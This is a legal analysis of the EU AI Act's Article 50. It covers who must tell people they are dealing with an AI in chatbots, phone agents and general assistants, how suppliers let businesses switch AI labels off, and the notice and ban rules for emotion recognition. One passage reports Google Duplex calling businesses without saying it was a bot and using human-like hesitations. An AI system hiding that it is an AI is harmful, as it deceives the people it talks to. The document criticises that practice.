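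Since the benefit and harm of reminders are both uncertain, their timing matters more than the number of hours between them. Under the EU's standard, a provider can remind a user when she starts planning a visit to Daniel, and can hold the reminder back while she is in acute distress and the system is directing her to a crisis line. New York's three-hour limit has no exception for that situation.

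The objection to reminders applies less to truthful answers, because the user has asked. The answer can still hurt, but Article 50(1) does not require the system to be blunt. If a lonely man asks his companion character Daniel, "Will you ever visit me?", the system has to tell him that it is an AI and cannot come. It can say this in one gentle sentence and then ask who could visit him.

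## Customer-service chatbots: who must give the notice

The company behind a companion app usually develops it and offers it to users itself, so that company must tell them they are talking to an AI. An online shop's chat window can involve three companies. One trains the language model, another builds a customer-service chatbot on top of it, and the shop puts the chatbot on its website, perhaps under a name the shop chose. Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. But the shop controls the website, and shoppers may never have heard of the other two companies.

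A shop that only uses someone else's chatbot is a deployer, and the European Commission's questions and answers list no duties for deployers that concern chatbots. If a shopper mistakes the chatbot for an employee, only the chatbot's provider can have broken Article 50(1).

### A ready-made chatbot under the supplier's name

If a bicycle shop subscribes to a chatbot and leaves the supplier's name on it, the supplier is the provider and the shop is a deployer. Under paragraph 11 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a company that offers a chatbot to other businesses under its own name is the provider, even if those businesses build it into their existing processes, as long as they can use it without modifications or additional components.

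The shop still has to give the chatbot its opening hours and returns policy. *Intercom AI Products*, Sher's guide to products from the software company Intercom, calls this "training" Intercom's chatbot, Fin. The word could cause confusion because the Commission says that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing one, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. But when a shop uploads its returns policy, Fin stores the text and looks it up when a customer asks about returns. The upload does not retrain the language model. Since Intercom built Fin to work with such content, uploading it is better seen as ordinary use than as a modification.

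### The same chatbot under the shop's name

Lawyers and other advisers disagree about whether the bicycle shop becomes the provider if it renames the chatbot "Emma" and replaces the logo with its own. According to the software company Opper's *EU AI Act Article 50*, the short test for a company's role is "whose name is on it", and putting one's own brand on someone else's system changes that role. By this test, the shop would become the provider. The test is easy to apply and matches what shoppers see, since the shop's name is the only company name in the chat window.

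However, the Act's definition also requires a provider to develop the system or have it developed, and a shop that only changes the name and logo does neither. Article 25 supports this objection. As Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* explains, a deployer that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system counts as its provider, and the original provider loses that status for that system. If a new name were enough under the general definition, the legislators would not have needed this special rule. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the rule does not apply to it. *Cybersecurity & Compliance* similarly says that, outside the high-risk category, a company becomes a provider mainly through meaningful development work, such as fine-tuning a model.

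The Guidelines do not settle the question. In the Commission's example, a company that takes over an existing system both modifies it and puts its own name on it. The Guidelines give no example of a company that only changes the name. The law firm ICTLC calls the line between providers and deployers blurry for white-label products, which suppliers make for other companies to offer under their own brands. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* also finds the distinction far from clear-cut.

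The stronger view is that the supplier remains the provider of "Emma". It developed the chatbot and sold it to the shop under its own name, and the shop doesn't change that by renaming it in the chat window. Even if an authority decided that the shop was also a provider, the supplier would probably still have the duty. In the Commission's example, the original provider stays responsible for the original system even after another company modifies it.

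If the shop instead pays a web agency to build a chatbot to its specifications, the shop "has it developed". The shop is then the provider if it runs the chatbot under its own name, even if it employs no programmers. This does not apply when an agency sells one finished chatbot to fifty shops under fifty names, because none of the shops commissioned it.

### Built on someone else's model, or in-house

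Companies that train language models sell access to them through programming interfaces, which let other software send text to a model and receive its reply. The bicycle shop's developers could write a program that sends each customer's question and the relevant order details to a model and displays the answer. The shop is then the provider of the chatbot. Opper says this is so even though the company "trained nothing". The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* also interprets Article 50 as applying to chatbots built on general-purpose models, not to the models themselves.

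A chatbot and the model it runs on can come from different companies, as with Fin. Sher lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies whose models Intercom can use, and a single product may use several models. Intercom chooses the models and builds Fin from them, so it is Fin's provider.

An interface can also give access to a finished chatbot instead of a bare model. *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Economy, reports that in April 2026 Intercom opened Fin to outside developers who spend at least $250,000 with the company. A developer might connect Fin to its own chat window, without the labels in Intercom's window. The Commission's example of a ready-made chatbot does not fit this case well, because the developer has to add a component. If the developer offers the result under its own name, it is probably the provider of a new system.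 Intercom could reduce the risk of a missing notice by having Fin identify itself as an AI in its first message, which the developer's window would display.

A shop that develops its whole chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer, so it alone is responsible if the notice is missing.

### What Fin's customers can switch off

The AI Economy reported in April 2026 that about 8,000 companies used Fin, which resolved two million customer issues a week. Intercom has since renamed itself Fin and kept the name "Intercom" for its customer-service software.

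Fin used to display "AI Agent" after its name whether or not the company using it wanted the label, and its replies carried a mark showing that they came from AI. Intercom's *AI Agent Disclosure* describes this as how Fin met the basic disclosure requirement. Intercom then removed the mark and, in *Let your customers know they’re speaking with an AI Agent* (2025), announced a setting to turn the label on or off. The label stayed on for companies already using Fin and was off by default for new ones. The cut-off was 10 July 2025 on Intercom's own messenger. Intercom's help page that also covers Fin on other companies' software gives 30 July 2025, and it still described the same defaults in August 2026.

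New customers instead get a suggested introductory message telling people that they are speaking with an "AI Agent" and can ask for the team at any time. In the simplest set-up, the message appears when someone opens a new conversation, which is when the Commission wants people to learn that they are dealing with an AI. A shop that accepts these settings therefore gives a notice.

But the shop can edit the message. If it writes "Hi, I'm Emma from support" and leaves the label off, nothing in the chat shows that Emma is an AI. Intercom suggests always keeping at least one of the label and a message that mentions the AI, and says it is not responsible for the consequences if a business disables both.

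A shop can fail to give the notice without meaning to hide the AI. The introductory message in the simple set-up works only in Intercom's messenger on websites and in mobile apps. A shop that uses Fin on WhatsApp, Instagram or SMS has to add its own notice through a workflow, a sequence of steps that the shop configures for each conversation. Workflows from before the cut-off also lack the message, and Intercom does not add it automatically.

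A greeting at the top of the chat also helps little when an employee joins and Fin later takes over again because, unlike a label beside the sender's name, it cannot show which replies come from the AI.

In emails, Fin adds a footer saying that the company's AI agent wrote the answer. The footer is on by default, but the shop can turn it off.

### Intercom's test of the introductory message

A business might hide the AI for fear that customers will refuse to deal with a machine. In an A/B test, Intercom compared conversations with and without its suggested introductory message for Fin, its chatbot. The message did not significantly affect how often Fin resolved the customer's issue, and customer satisfaction scores rose.

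The result weakens the commercial case for leaving the message out, and it comes from a company that would have had little reason to offer the switch if its customers did not want one. But Intercom's help page gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how much satisfaction rose. The resolution rate may also have fallen, even though the change was not significant, and readers cannot tell how large a fall the test could have missed.

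It is also unclear which part of the message pleased customers. The message both discloses the AI and offers access to the human team, and people who know they can reach a person may be more patient with a chatbot. A test of the disclosure alone would give both groups the same offer and mention the AI to only one of them. Intercom also does not say whether both groups could see the "AI Agent" label. If they could, the test compared customers who received two notices with customers who received one, and it does not show how customers respond when they receive none.

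### Zendesk, eDesk and Octocom

Zendesk, another large supplier of customer-service software, also reduced its labelling but made the decision itself. Until March 2026, its web chat displayed "Generated by AI" under every AI message. The company then replaced this with a label on the AI agent's name that appears once per group of messages (Zendesk, 2026). It argued that the law requires transparent disclosure but not a footer on each message, and that the footers made conversations noisy and took up too much space. Zendesk made the change automatically for all customers and planned to extend the new label to mobile and social media channels.

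The new design fits the Guidelines reasonably well. If an AI sends three messages in a row, one label on its name covers all three, and a new label can show when the AI returns after an employee has written. But if the customer types first, the label arrives too late, so the shop still needs a greeting or a notice in the empty chat window.

eDesk, which makes support software for online sellers, gives businesses a template for chatbots whose opening message already discloses the AI. A business that starts from scratch or replaces the message has to add its own notice. For email, an administrator can turn on a standard sentence: "This reply was written by AI." It is plainer than Intercom's "AI Agent", since "agent" is also a common word for a human employee in customer service. eDesk also tells businesses to write "AI" explicitly and to use their customers' language. It recommends keeping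 the disclosure on, but a business may switch it off "at your own risk".

Octocom, which supplies customer-service bots to online shops, leaves even more to the business. Its disclosure mechanisms are all opt-in, so a shop that changes nothing may give no notice. On a help page written or updated after the duty began, Octocom says it cannot reliably determine which shoppers the Act covers. It adds that some merchants find conversations run more naturally without a disclosure, and it supports that choice for shops that do not serve EU customers.

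Octocom explains that ordinary software inserts its introductory messages, email signatures and recorded greetings, so these appear every time. On WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and SMS, the company instead recommends a "bot rule", an instruction telling the AI to introduce itself. Octocom calls such rules reliable but not mechanical, which means the model can fail to follow them. Shops that want certainty can send EU customers to a separate bot with the notice built in.

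Octocom also shows shops how to limit the notice to the EU. A shop can run one chat window with a notice on its .de site and another without one on its .com site, or ask for the customer's country in a contact form. Sorting customers by web address will miss some EU customers, such as a Belgian who orders from the .com site. Octocom and eDesk both treat the customer's location as what decides whether the notice is required. But a supplier that sells its chatbot to a shop in Munich has placed it on the EU market, and Article 50(1) contains no exception for the shop's American customers. Showing every customer the notice avoids both problems.

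### Contracts and usage policies

Suppliers also pass the duty on to their customers by contract. Intercom's terms require customers to ensure that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system" and that nobody falsely presents the AI's output as human. Helpshift's *Product Specific Terms* contain almost the same clause and add that a customer can comply by giving the bot an appropriate name or greeting.

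These clauses make commercial sense because the shop controls the chat's final appearance, but they bind only the companies that sign the contract. If a shop removes the notice, Intercom may be able to claim damages or suspend the account. The shopper cannot enforce the clause, and the contract cannot release Intercom from a duty that the Act imposes on providers.

Some suppliers say the duty itself belongs to the shop. eDesk says that under the AI Act, businesses deploying AI systems are responsible for informing their customers. Octocom says the same, adding that this is so "by design", and Intercom calls disclosure a key obligation of deployers. Article 50(1) places the duty on providers, so these suppliers are right about a shop that has built its own chatbot but wrong about one that rents a finished product. *AI transparency under the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard,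 correctly places the duty on providers, notes that it will be particularly relevant for companies that use chatbots with customers, and advises businesses to determine their role for each use of AI.

Zendesk's *AI Services Addendum* divides the work differently. Customers agree to notify chatbot users where the law requires it, and to meet any notice and transparency requirements. Zendesk calls itself "the provider of the AI Services", perhaps only in the everyday sense, and accepts responsibility for developing them in line with the law. That promise may make Zendesk responsible for the notice after all, because Article 50(1) governs how providers design and develop their systems.

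Suppliers buy access to models from the companies that train them, and those companies also set conditions. Intercom says the major model suppliers commonly require that people be told about the AI. Its contract passes their policies on to the shops, and which ones apply depends on where Intercom hosts the shop's data. Shops with data in the United States or Australia must follow OpenAI's usage policies and its policy on sharing and publication. For shops with data in the EU, the contract instead lists Microsoft's acceptable use policy, its terms for generative AI and its code of conduct for the Azure OpenAI service. A bicycle shop that rents Fin may therefore have to give a notice under the rules of a company it has no direct contract with, even though it is only a deployer under the Act.

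Model companies cannot easily check whether shops comply. Sher explains that they automatically check the text they receive for harmful or illegal content and do not keep the text afterwards. These checks would not detect a missing label, because the label appears in the chat window and not in the text that Intercom sends to the model. The policies give a model company grounds to act after a complaint, but they are unlikely to reveal many missing notices.

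### Does an off switch count as design?

Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that their systems are "designed and developed in such a way" that people are informed they are dealing with AI. A supplier could argue that it complies if it builds in a label and a greeting, recommends both and requires its customers by contract to use at least one. The Commission lets providers choose the technique, and nothing in the Act forbids settings that let customers turn a notice off. A shop may also have a good reason to turn off the supplier's label, such as a larger notice of its own above the chat window. Some customers use the software for an internal helpdesk whose trained staff know that they are using AI, so the exception for obvious cases may apply. Octocom points out that the supplier often cannot tell these cases apart.

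The supplier can also cite the Guidelines, which make providers responsible for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". If the shop removed a working notice that came with the chatbot, the supplier might say that the shop is no longer using the system as delivered.

This last argument is weak because the switch is part of what the supplier delivered. A shop that changes a setting is using the chatbot as the supplier built it, whereas a shop that rewrites the code is changing the product. The Commission also expects providers to ensure that people are "effectively and consistently informed" throughout the system's life, "irrespective of who the deployers or other users of the system are". If deployers can freely remove every notice, whether people learn that they are talking to an AI depends entirely on who the deployer is.

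The wording of the Act supports the same conclusion. Providers must "ensure" a result, which requires more than making it possible. Deployers have no duty of their own to announce a chatbot, so if the supplier's argument were accepted, the supplier could comply by offering a notice, the shop could remove it without breaking Article 50(1), and the shopper would not be told that the chatbot is an AI. It is hard to believe that the legislators intended a duty that the two companies could avoid so easily.

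However, the Guidelines do not mention off switches and are not binding, so a court could still accept a supplier's argument that a default notice and a contractual obligation are enough. Intercom would have a better case than Octocom, because a new Fin customer who keeps the suggested message informs people, while Octocom's customers have to act before anyone learns about the AI. Zendesk's automatic label comes closest to what the Commission describes.

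A supplier could lower its legal risk and still let shops change the settings. It could let a shop choose between a label and a greeting, but refuse to publish a chatbot with neither unless the shop states why no notice is needed, for example because only trained staff can open the chat. The software could also check an edited greeting and keep the label on if the new text no longer mentions AI. These checks would not catch every shop that gives a false reason, but they would stop a shop from removing the last notice by accident. The supplier could also show an authority that it had designed the product to inform people.

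## Notices in phone agents and general assistants

A chat window can display an AI label throughout a conversation, but a caller usually hears a phone agent's notice only once. Klearcom's *What the EU AI Act Means for Contact Center Calls* says callers can miss the notice because of poor audio, a cut-off announcement or a misrouted call. Klearcom, which sells phone line testing, has found silent greetings on calls that connected normally, but it gives no figures on how often this happens. If a greeting is set up but callers can't hear it, the provider has not fulfilled its duty to inform them.

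### Google Duplex

Concern about AI callers became widely known in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, software that phones businesses on a user's behalf. According to BNN Bloomberg (2018), it spoke to a hair salon's receptionist, using "ums" and "hmms", and booked a table by speaking to a restaurant employee. Critics objected that Google was having robots talk to people who did not realise it. Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* reports that Duplex neither introduced itself as a bot nor played a tone, and that critics called the hesitations "deception by design".

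Google replied that it was designing the Duplex feature "with disclosure built-in". Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, thought Google had recognized the problem late. At the time, Google's executives had no clear answer on whether such software should have to identify itself.

If Duplex called a salon in Lyon today, the EU AI Act would require Google to make it say at the start of the call that it is an AI. Under the Guidelines, it should also name the customer it is calling for. The Act does not ban Duplex's "ums", but they make it harder for a provider to argue that the caller is obviously an AI.

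### Spoken notices and reminders

The European Commission suggests periodic reminders in longer calls "as appropriate", in particular after interruptions or when the AI's role changes. These are in addition to the spoken statement at the start, which tones cannot replace. The Commission does not define a longer call. A two-minute call to move a dental appointment would hardly need a reminder, but a forty-minute call about a rejected insurance claim probably would, because the Commission counts insurance and complaints handling among the contexts in which people are more likely to be misled.

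Many calls begin with a phone menu, in which a recorded voice asks the caller to press a number. A menu that only follows fixed rules is not an AI system and needs no notice, but an AI agent reached through it does. A company could announce the agent in the menu, for example with "press two for our AI agent". That would be early enough, but callers transferred to the agent from another department could bypass the menu and would then miss the notice.

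The Commission gives no example of a phone agent leaving a voicemail, but it counts AI content that elicits a human response as interaction. If an agent leaves a message asking a customer to call back, the message should therefore include the notice.

### How suppliers wrote the greeting

telli, a supplier of phone agents, advises its customers to introduce the agent as an "AI assistant" right in the greeting. It adds that the notice should in any case come before the conversation turns to its actual topic or the other person shares sensitive information. This outer limit is looser than the Act. An agent that asks "Am I speaking to Mrs Keller? How are you today?" has not reached its topic, but it has already interacted with her. Companies should therefore follow telli's main recommendation and put the notice in the greeting.

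telli also offers an AI tool called Charlie that can write the greeting and checks, when a customer publishes an agent, that it meets the legal requirements. Much depends on whether a failed check stops the customer from publishing, which telli's instructions do not mention. If it does, telli goes further than the chatbot suppliers who let a shop switch off every notice.

Zeeg's *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026) appeared on 3 August, the day after the duty began. Zeeg's new phone agents come with a welcome message telling callers they are speaking with an AI. Customers can edit the message, and a note beside the text field explains why the disclosure matters. If the agent uses emotion recognition, Zeeg displays a separate warning about the additional duty. The announcement covers only new agents, although Article 50(1) gives older ones no grace period. A doctor's practice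 that set up its phone bot in the spring may therefore have had to add the disclosure itself.

LoyJoy, whose platform runs chatbots and phone agents, added its standard phone greeting to its AI Act statement on 6 May 2026, two days before the Commission released its draft guidelines. The statement was first published in 2025. The greeting LoyJoy supplies begins "Hello, I am the AI telephone assistant of", followed by the company's name. The agent then tells callers that the system will store the call temporarily and asks how it can help. "AI" is the fifth word, so even an impatient caller is likely to hear it. Klearcom advises against hiding the notice inside a long greeting.

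LoyJoy lets customers change the greeting but warns those who remove the notice that "you are responsible for the legal assessment of your modified greeting". The warning may prevent careless edits but, like the chatbot suppliers' contracts, it does not transfer a provider's duty to the customer. LoyJoy calls itself a platform provider and its customer the operator of the specific AI system. That may be right for a customer who uses the platform to develop its own phone agent, but probably not for one who only adds its company name to a ready-made agent.

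Both suppliers treat call recording separately from the AI notice. According to telli, companies in Germany need the caller's explicit consent to record the audio, and its software can wait to record until the caller agrees. Callers can't tell from "We may record this call" that an AI is speaking, so a greeting that has to cover both should start with the AI notice.

### A call that changes hands

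Callers can miss the notice if they interrupt the greeting. Suppose Jonas phones his electricity company because his bill has doubled, and he starts to complain after the phone agent says "Hello, I am". The agent stops to listen, so he doesn't hear the notice, although the system may log the greeting as played. The provider could make the first sentence impossible to interrupt or, more politely, have the agent repeat the notice in its next reply. Klearcom recommends calling the public number to test what happens when a caller interrupts or stays silent, and keeping the recordings. The provider could later use these to show an authority what callers heard.

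The agent then transfers Jonas to an employee, Petra. As in a chat, the rule does not require an announcement when a human takes over, though it would help Jonas if Petra said that she is human.

Petra hands the call back to the AI agent for a meter reading. Jonas should get a second notice, because on the phone no label shows him that the AI has returned. "You're back with the AI agent" would be enough. The provider could argue that no second notice is due because Jonas's first interaction with the AI was at the start of the call, but this argument would be weak even if he had heard the greeting. If the electricity company uses another supplier's AI system for meter readings, this is Jonas's first interaction with that system, and its provider must ensure that he gets a notice.

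Finally, the agent asks for the account holder, Jonas's mother, and he passes her the phone. She needs a notice too. Unlike a chatbot on a shared tablet, the agent has asked to speak to someone else, so the provider can design it to introduce itself again when she answers.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

People usually open a general assistant because they want to use an AI, so its provider has a better argument than an electricity company for leaving out the notice. Assistant providers' help pages on the AI Act mainly cover other duties.

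In early September 2026, OpenAI's help page on the AI Act covered banned uses, training data summaries and the marking of AI-generated content. It did not mention the notice that Article 50(1) requires or what ChatGPT shows its users. OpenAI tells customers and developers that they are responsible for assessing their own legal obligations, but OpenAI is itself the provider of ChatGPT.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 embed an imperceptible watermark in their text, and the company has been adding watermarks to older models. The watermark implements Article 50(2), on marking content, and applies worldwide. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that it comes with no visible label, so it cannot serve as a notice that a chatbot is AI. Anthropic advises businesses that build products on Claude to assess their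 own obligations under Article 50.

Claude can also hold spoken conversations. Anthropic's *Use voice mode* tells users to tap a sound-wave symbol, choose a voice and start speaking. Anthropic limits the choice of voices to prevent Claude from impersonating specific people. Neither the instructions nor the list of safety measures mentions a spoken statement that Claude is an AI. In the European Commission's example, by contrast, a voice assistant says it is an AI at the start of a session.

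The missing statement probably matters little to the person who opened the app. That person speaks first, so a notice in Claude's first reply would come too late, and a line on the screen would reach them sooner. But Anthropic recommends voice mode for people whose hands are busy, and Claude listens continuously by default. If a father asks for a recipe while cooking, his daughter may walk in and join the conversation without having seen the screen. She would also have missed a spoken notice at the start of the session, but a truthful answer would help her if she asked who was talking.

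Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, as of March 2026, mentions "disclaimers within the Gemini experience" about the limits of the technology. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, which uses the product as a design example, describes a message telling users that Gemini can make mistakes and that they should double-check its answers. The first screen in the example welcomes people to "Gemini, your personal assistant" and mentions that Google uses chats to improve "Google AI".

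Google may have changed this screen since, but it shows how a disclaimer differs from a notice. Human assistants also make mistakes, and a company could use conversations between people to improve its AI, so a user would have to infer from the product and its setting that an AI is replying. The Commission accepts relying on that inference only where the exception for obvious AI applies.

### Meta AI inside WhatsApp

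People also encounter Meta AI in apps they open to message friends. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced that the assistant would appear in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users would open it through a blue circle. BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* reported that WhatsApp users could not remove the circle from their chat list.

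In WhatsApp, the blue circle that leads to Meta AI does not itself show that the service is an AI, but the text around it does. The search bar reads "Ask Meta AI or Search". When a person first opens the chat, a message says that the service "uses AI models to provide responses", as quoted by the encrypted email company Tuta. According to the Irish online-safety site Webwise, the message also says that the chatbot can see only what people share with it directly. Meta's wording is better than the purely technical descriptions that the Commission rejects, because it uses the familiar term "AI" and explains that the AI provides the responses. Since the message appears before the user types, it would probably count as a valid notice.

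Disclosure is harder in group chats, where any member can bring in the assistant by typing "@Meta AI". Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) explained that the assistant could not join a chat or send the first message by itself, and that it read only messages invoking it. The member who types the command knows an AI will answer, but the others may never have opened Meta AI or seen its opening message. If one of them replies to the assistant, only its name discloses that it is an AI. The name "Meta AI" at least includes "AI", unlike "Claude" or "Gemini".

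Businesses can also use Meta's AI to answer their customers, who may well expect to reach an employee. Meta (2025) labels these replies "generated by AI", a practice it described a year before the duty began. The wording is clear, but like Zendesk's label, it appears too late for customers who write first, because they see it only when they get a reply.

### Obvious AI or existing labels?

None of these company pages announces a new chat notice for August 2026. The companies probably either consider it obvious that their assistants are AI or regard the wording already in their apps as sufficient. This is an inference, since none of them explains its legal reasoning there, and a provider that relies on the exception does not have to publish its reasons. Meta's labels suggest that it relies on existing wording. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages fit both explanations, because an app can display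 a notice that its help pages do not describe.

The Commission reads the exception narrowly, so using existing wording is safer than relying on it, but the wording has to identify the other party as an AI. A disclaimer about mistakes can do this if it begins "This is an AI" and the user can see it before typing the first message.

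## Emotion recognition and the duty to tell people about it

Under Article 50(3), a company that uses software to work out from the pitch of callers' voices whether they are angry must, as the software's deployer, tell them it is doing this. Callers would not learn this from hearing "I am an AI assistant". The duty applies even if no AI talks to anyone, for example if an employee takes the call and software analyses the recording overnight.

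An emotion recognition system is an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Guidelines refer to separate guidelines on high-risk systems for the details of this definition. When the duty began in August 2026, those existed only as a draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Much of the draft repeats the Commission's earlier *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

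### Biometric data

Biometric data come from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Physical and physiological characteristics are features such as the contours of a face or the pattern of veins in a hand, while behavioural ones include how a person walks or types. In its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission also counts voice, eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity as behavioural. Software that follows a man through a station by his red scarf does not use biometric data, because the scarf is not a characteristic of his body or behaviour.

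The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. It covers such data only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, a condition that the AI Act leaves out. A call centre that measures the pitch of callers' voices therefore uses biometric data under the AI Act even if it never tries to identify them.

### Emotions, intentions and physical states

The definition covers both identifying and inferring emotions. A system identifies an emotion if it matches a face or voice with a pattern programmed in advance. It infers an emotion if it deduces the emotion, for instance with a model that has learned from many recordings what anger sounds like.

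The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. Recital 18 of the Act lists emotions such as happiness, sadness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and a company cannot avoid the definition by calling anger an "attitude". The definition also covers intentions. The draft on high-risk systems gives the example of a police body camera whose software analyses people's walk, posture and face to assess whether they are likely to start a fight.

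Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness from emotion recognition. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera without using emotion recognition. If the software inferred from the smiles that a newsreader was happy, it would be emotion recognition, and the Act would ban it because she is at work.

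That conclusion might well be wrong, since newsreaders also smile out of politeness. The Act's preamble expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. But the definition depends on a system's purpose, so a company cannot avoid the notice by arguing that its software often misjudges people.

### An angry caller, a filmed player and a tired driver

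Suppose an airline's AI phone agent speaks more slowly and offers to fetch an employee when a caller sounds angry. If it detects anger from tone, pitch or volume, it is an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's draft gives almost the same example of a call centre that analyses customers' voices to decide when to pass them to a human.

The answer changes if the agent converts speech into text and reacts only to phrases such as "this is the third time I've called". In the Commission's view, inferring emotions from typed text does not rely on biometric data. The Commission does not discuss transcripts of speech, but the same reasoning should apply as long as the system evaluates only the caller's words, not how she says them.

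An agent that transfers every caller above a certain volume is harder to classify. If it transfers loud callers because they are probably angry, it uses volume to infer an emotion and the exclusion no longer applies, though the airline could argue that the agent only detects a raised voice. An agent that asked loud callers to hold the phone further away would infer nothing about their feelings.

Some voice models process sound directly and may respond to a caller's tone without a built-in emotion detector. This incidental ability should not make a model an emotion recognition system, because the definition refers to a system's purpose. The airline would lose this argument if it told the agent to listen for anger. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines on banned practices also includes technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when it reaches the market, which is less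 favourable to companies.

A computer game that films the player's face to measure excitement or frustration is a clear case of emotion recognition. In the Commission's draft example, the system tracks posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze so that the company can improve the game. A driver-fatigue camera tracks the same things, but it falls outside the definition because drowsiness is a physical state. The classification therefore depends on what the software infers. The same camera would become part of an emotion recognition system if an update made the car detect when drivers are angry and play them calming music.

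In a private car, there may be nobody who has to give notice of emotion recognition, because the duty falls on deployers and a driver who uses the feature privately is not one. The same applies to a smartwatch that tells its owner he seems sad, which the Commission's draft classifies as emotion recognition even if only he sees the result. The manufacturer would have to inform him only if it also used the system under its own authority, for example to study its customers' moods. A game company that measures players' reactions for its own purposes is a deployer for this reason.

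A chatbot that reads only text is not an emotion recognition system, even if it infers emotions. If a widow writes to a companion app about her husband's death, the app can recognise her grief and adjust its replies without a notice under Article 50(3), though she must still be told that she is talking to an AI. If the app also analyses her typing rhythm to judge her mood, it uses biometric data, and its deployer must also tell her about the emotion recognition. Under the Commission's draft, companion apps may also qualify as emotion recognition systems if they infer emotions from voice or video calls.

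### Banned at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban responds to the imbalance of power there, since employees and students can hardly refuse. The European Commission extends it to job applicants, trainees, volunteers and people applying to a school or university. The ban doesn't cover someone who chooses to use a language-learning app with emotion recognition at home, but a school may not require its pupils to use the same app.

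The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means therapeutic use of an approved medical device, such as one that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. Monitoring staff for stress, burnout or depression does not qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer may be able to measure stress in people who handle dangerous chemicals, but cannot measure it in cashiers to prevent theft.

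The ban protects workers and students but not the customers they deal with, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. A call centre may therefore analyse whether its customers are angry, but not whether its employees are. Both voices are in the same recording, so the software has to separate them and analyse only the customer's emotions. The Commission allows one use on employees, for their personal training, provided the results do not reach the personnel department or affect the employment relationship.

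### High-risk elsewhere, but not until December 2027

The AI Act classes emotion recognition systems that it does not ban as high-risk, and the European Commission's Article 50 Guidelines apply this to all of them. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems leave room to exempt systems that do not materially influence decisions, but systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects of someone by automated means, which most emotion recognition does.

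The AI Omnibus delays the high-risk requirements for these systems until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the affected fields. The delay also covers a separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's high-risk requirements begin generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. According to the European Commission, this exception does not affect Article 50. A call centre using emotion recognition software from 2024 has therefore had to inform its callers since 2 August 2026, although the software may never have to meet the high-risk standards for accuracy and human oversight.

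Until December 2027, the notice and data protection law are the main protections for a customer whose voice a company analyses for emotions. The GDPR requires the company to have a legal basis for the analysis and to tell her about it. She may also have a right to object.

### What the deployer has to tell people

The deployer of an emotion recognition system must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, that it is operating, no later than their first exposure. The European Commission accepts written or spoken notices, standardised icons and combinations of these, depending on the place, the audience and how long the exposure lasts. The EU's new icons are for AI-generated content, so a deployer that wants a symbol for emotion recognition has to find or design another one, and would be wise to add words.

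For a computer game, the Commission suggests a centrally placed pop-up before the game starts to tell players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. Both parts matter because a player who reads only that the camera is on may think the game shows her picture to other players. Similarly, a caller who hears only "We record calls for training purposes" does not learn that software will look for anger in her voice.

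The deployer does not have to explain in the notice why it wants to know how people feel, or whether the system also processes the data for anything else. It usually has to explain this under the GDPR, which requires organisations to state why they process personal data. The Commission allows deployers to include the emotion notice in their data protection information, but that information must then be as easy to notice as Article 50(5) requires, so a sentence deep in a privacy policy would not be enough.

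If an AI phone agent analyses callers' emotions, one greeting can contain both the AI notice and the emotion notice: "You are talking to an AI, which also analyses your voice to estimate how you feel."

### Recordings that a company analyses later

The timing rule is hard to apply when a company decides to analyse a recording only after making it. Suppose Sara phones her insurer about a burst pipe, and the insurer records the call as evidence of what she reported. Six months later, it buys software that detects frustration in voices and wants to run it on old recordings. Sara is entitled to a notice because the duty also covers recordings, but the European Commission does not explain when her first exposure occurs.

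If the exposure took place during the call, the insurer could no longer comply, because it would have had to announce a system it had not yet decided to buy. On this reading, Article 50(3) would in effect prohibit analysing any recording made without the notice, which would be a drastic result for a provision that only requires that people be informed.

The more convincing reading is that Sara is first exposed when the software processes her voice, because Article 50(3) concerns people exposed to the system, and during her call there was only a recorder. The insurer can then still comply by informing her before it starts the analysis, for example by email. The GDPR similarly requires an organisation to inform people before it uses their personal data for a new purpose. Informing Sara after the analysis would be too late on either reading.

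This solution works only if the insurer can reach the people in its recordings. It has Sara's address, but it may not have the address of a neighbour who phoned to report water coming through the ceiling. Article 50(3) has no exception for people who are hard to find, so the insurer should leave the neighbour's call out of the analysis.

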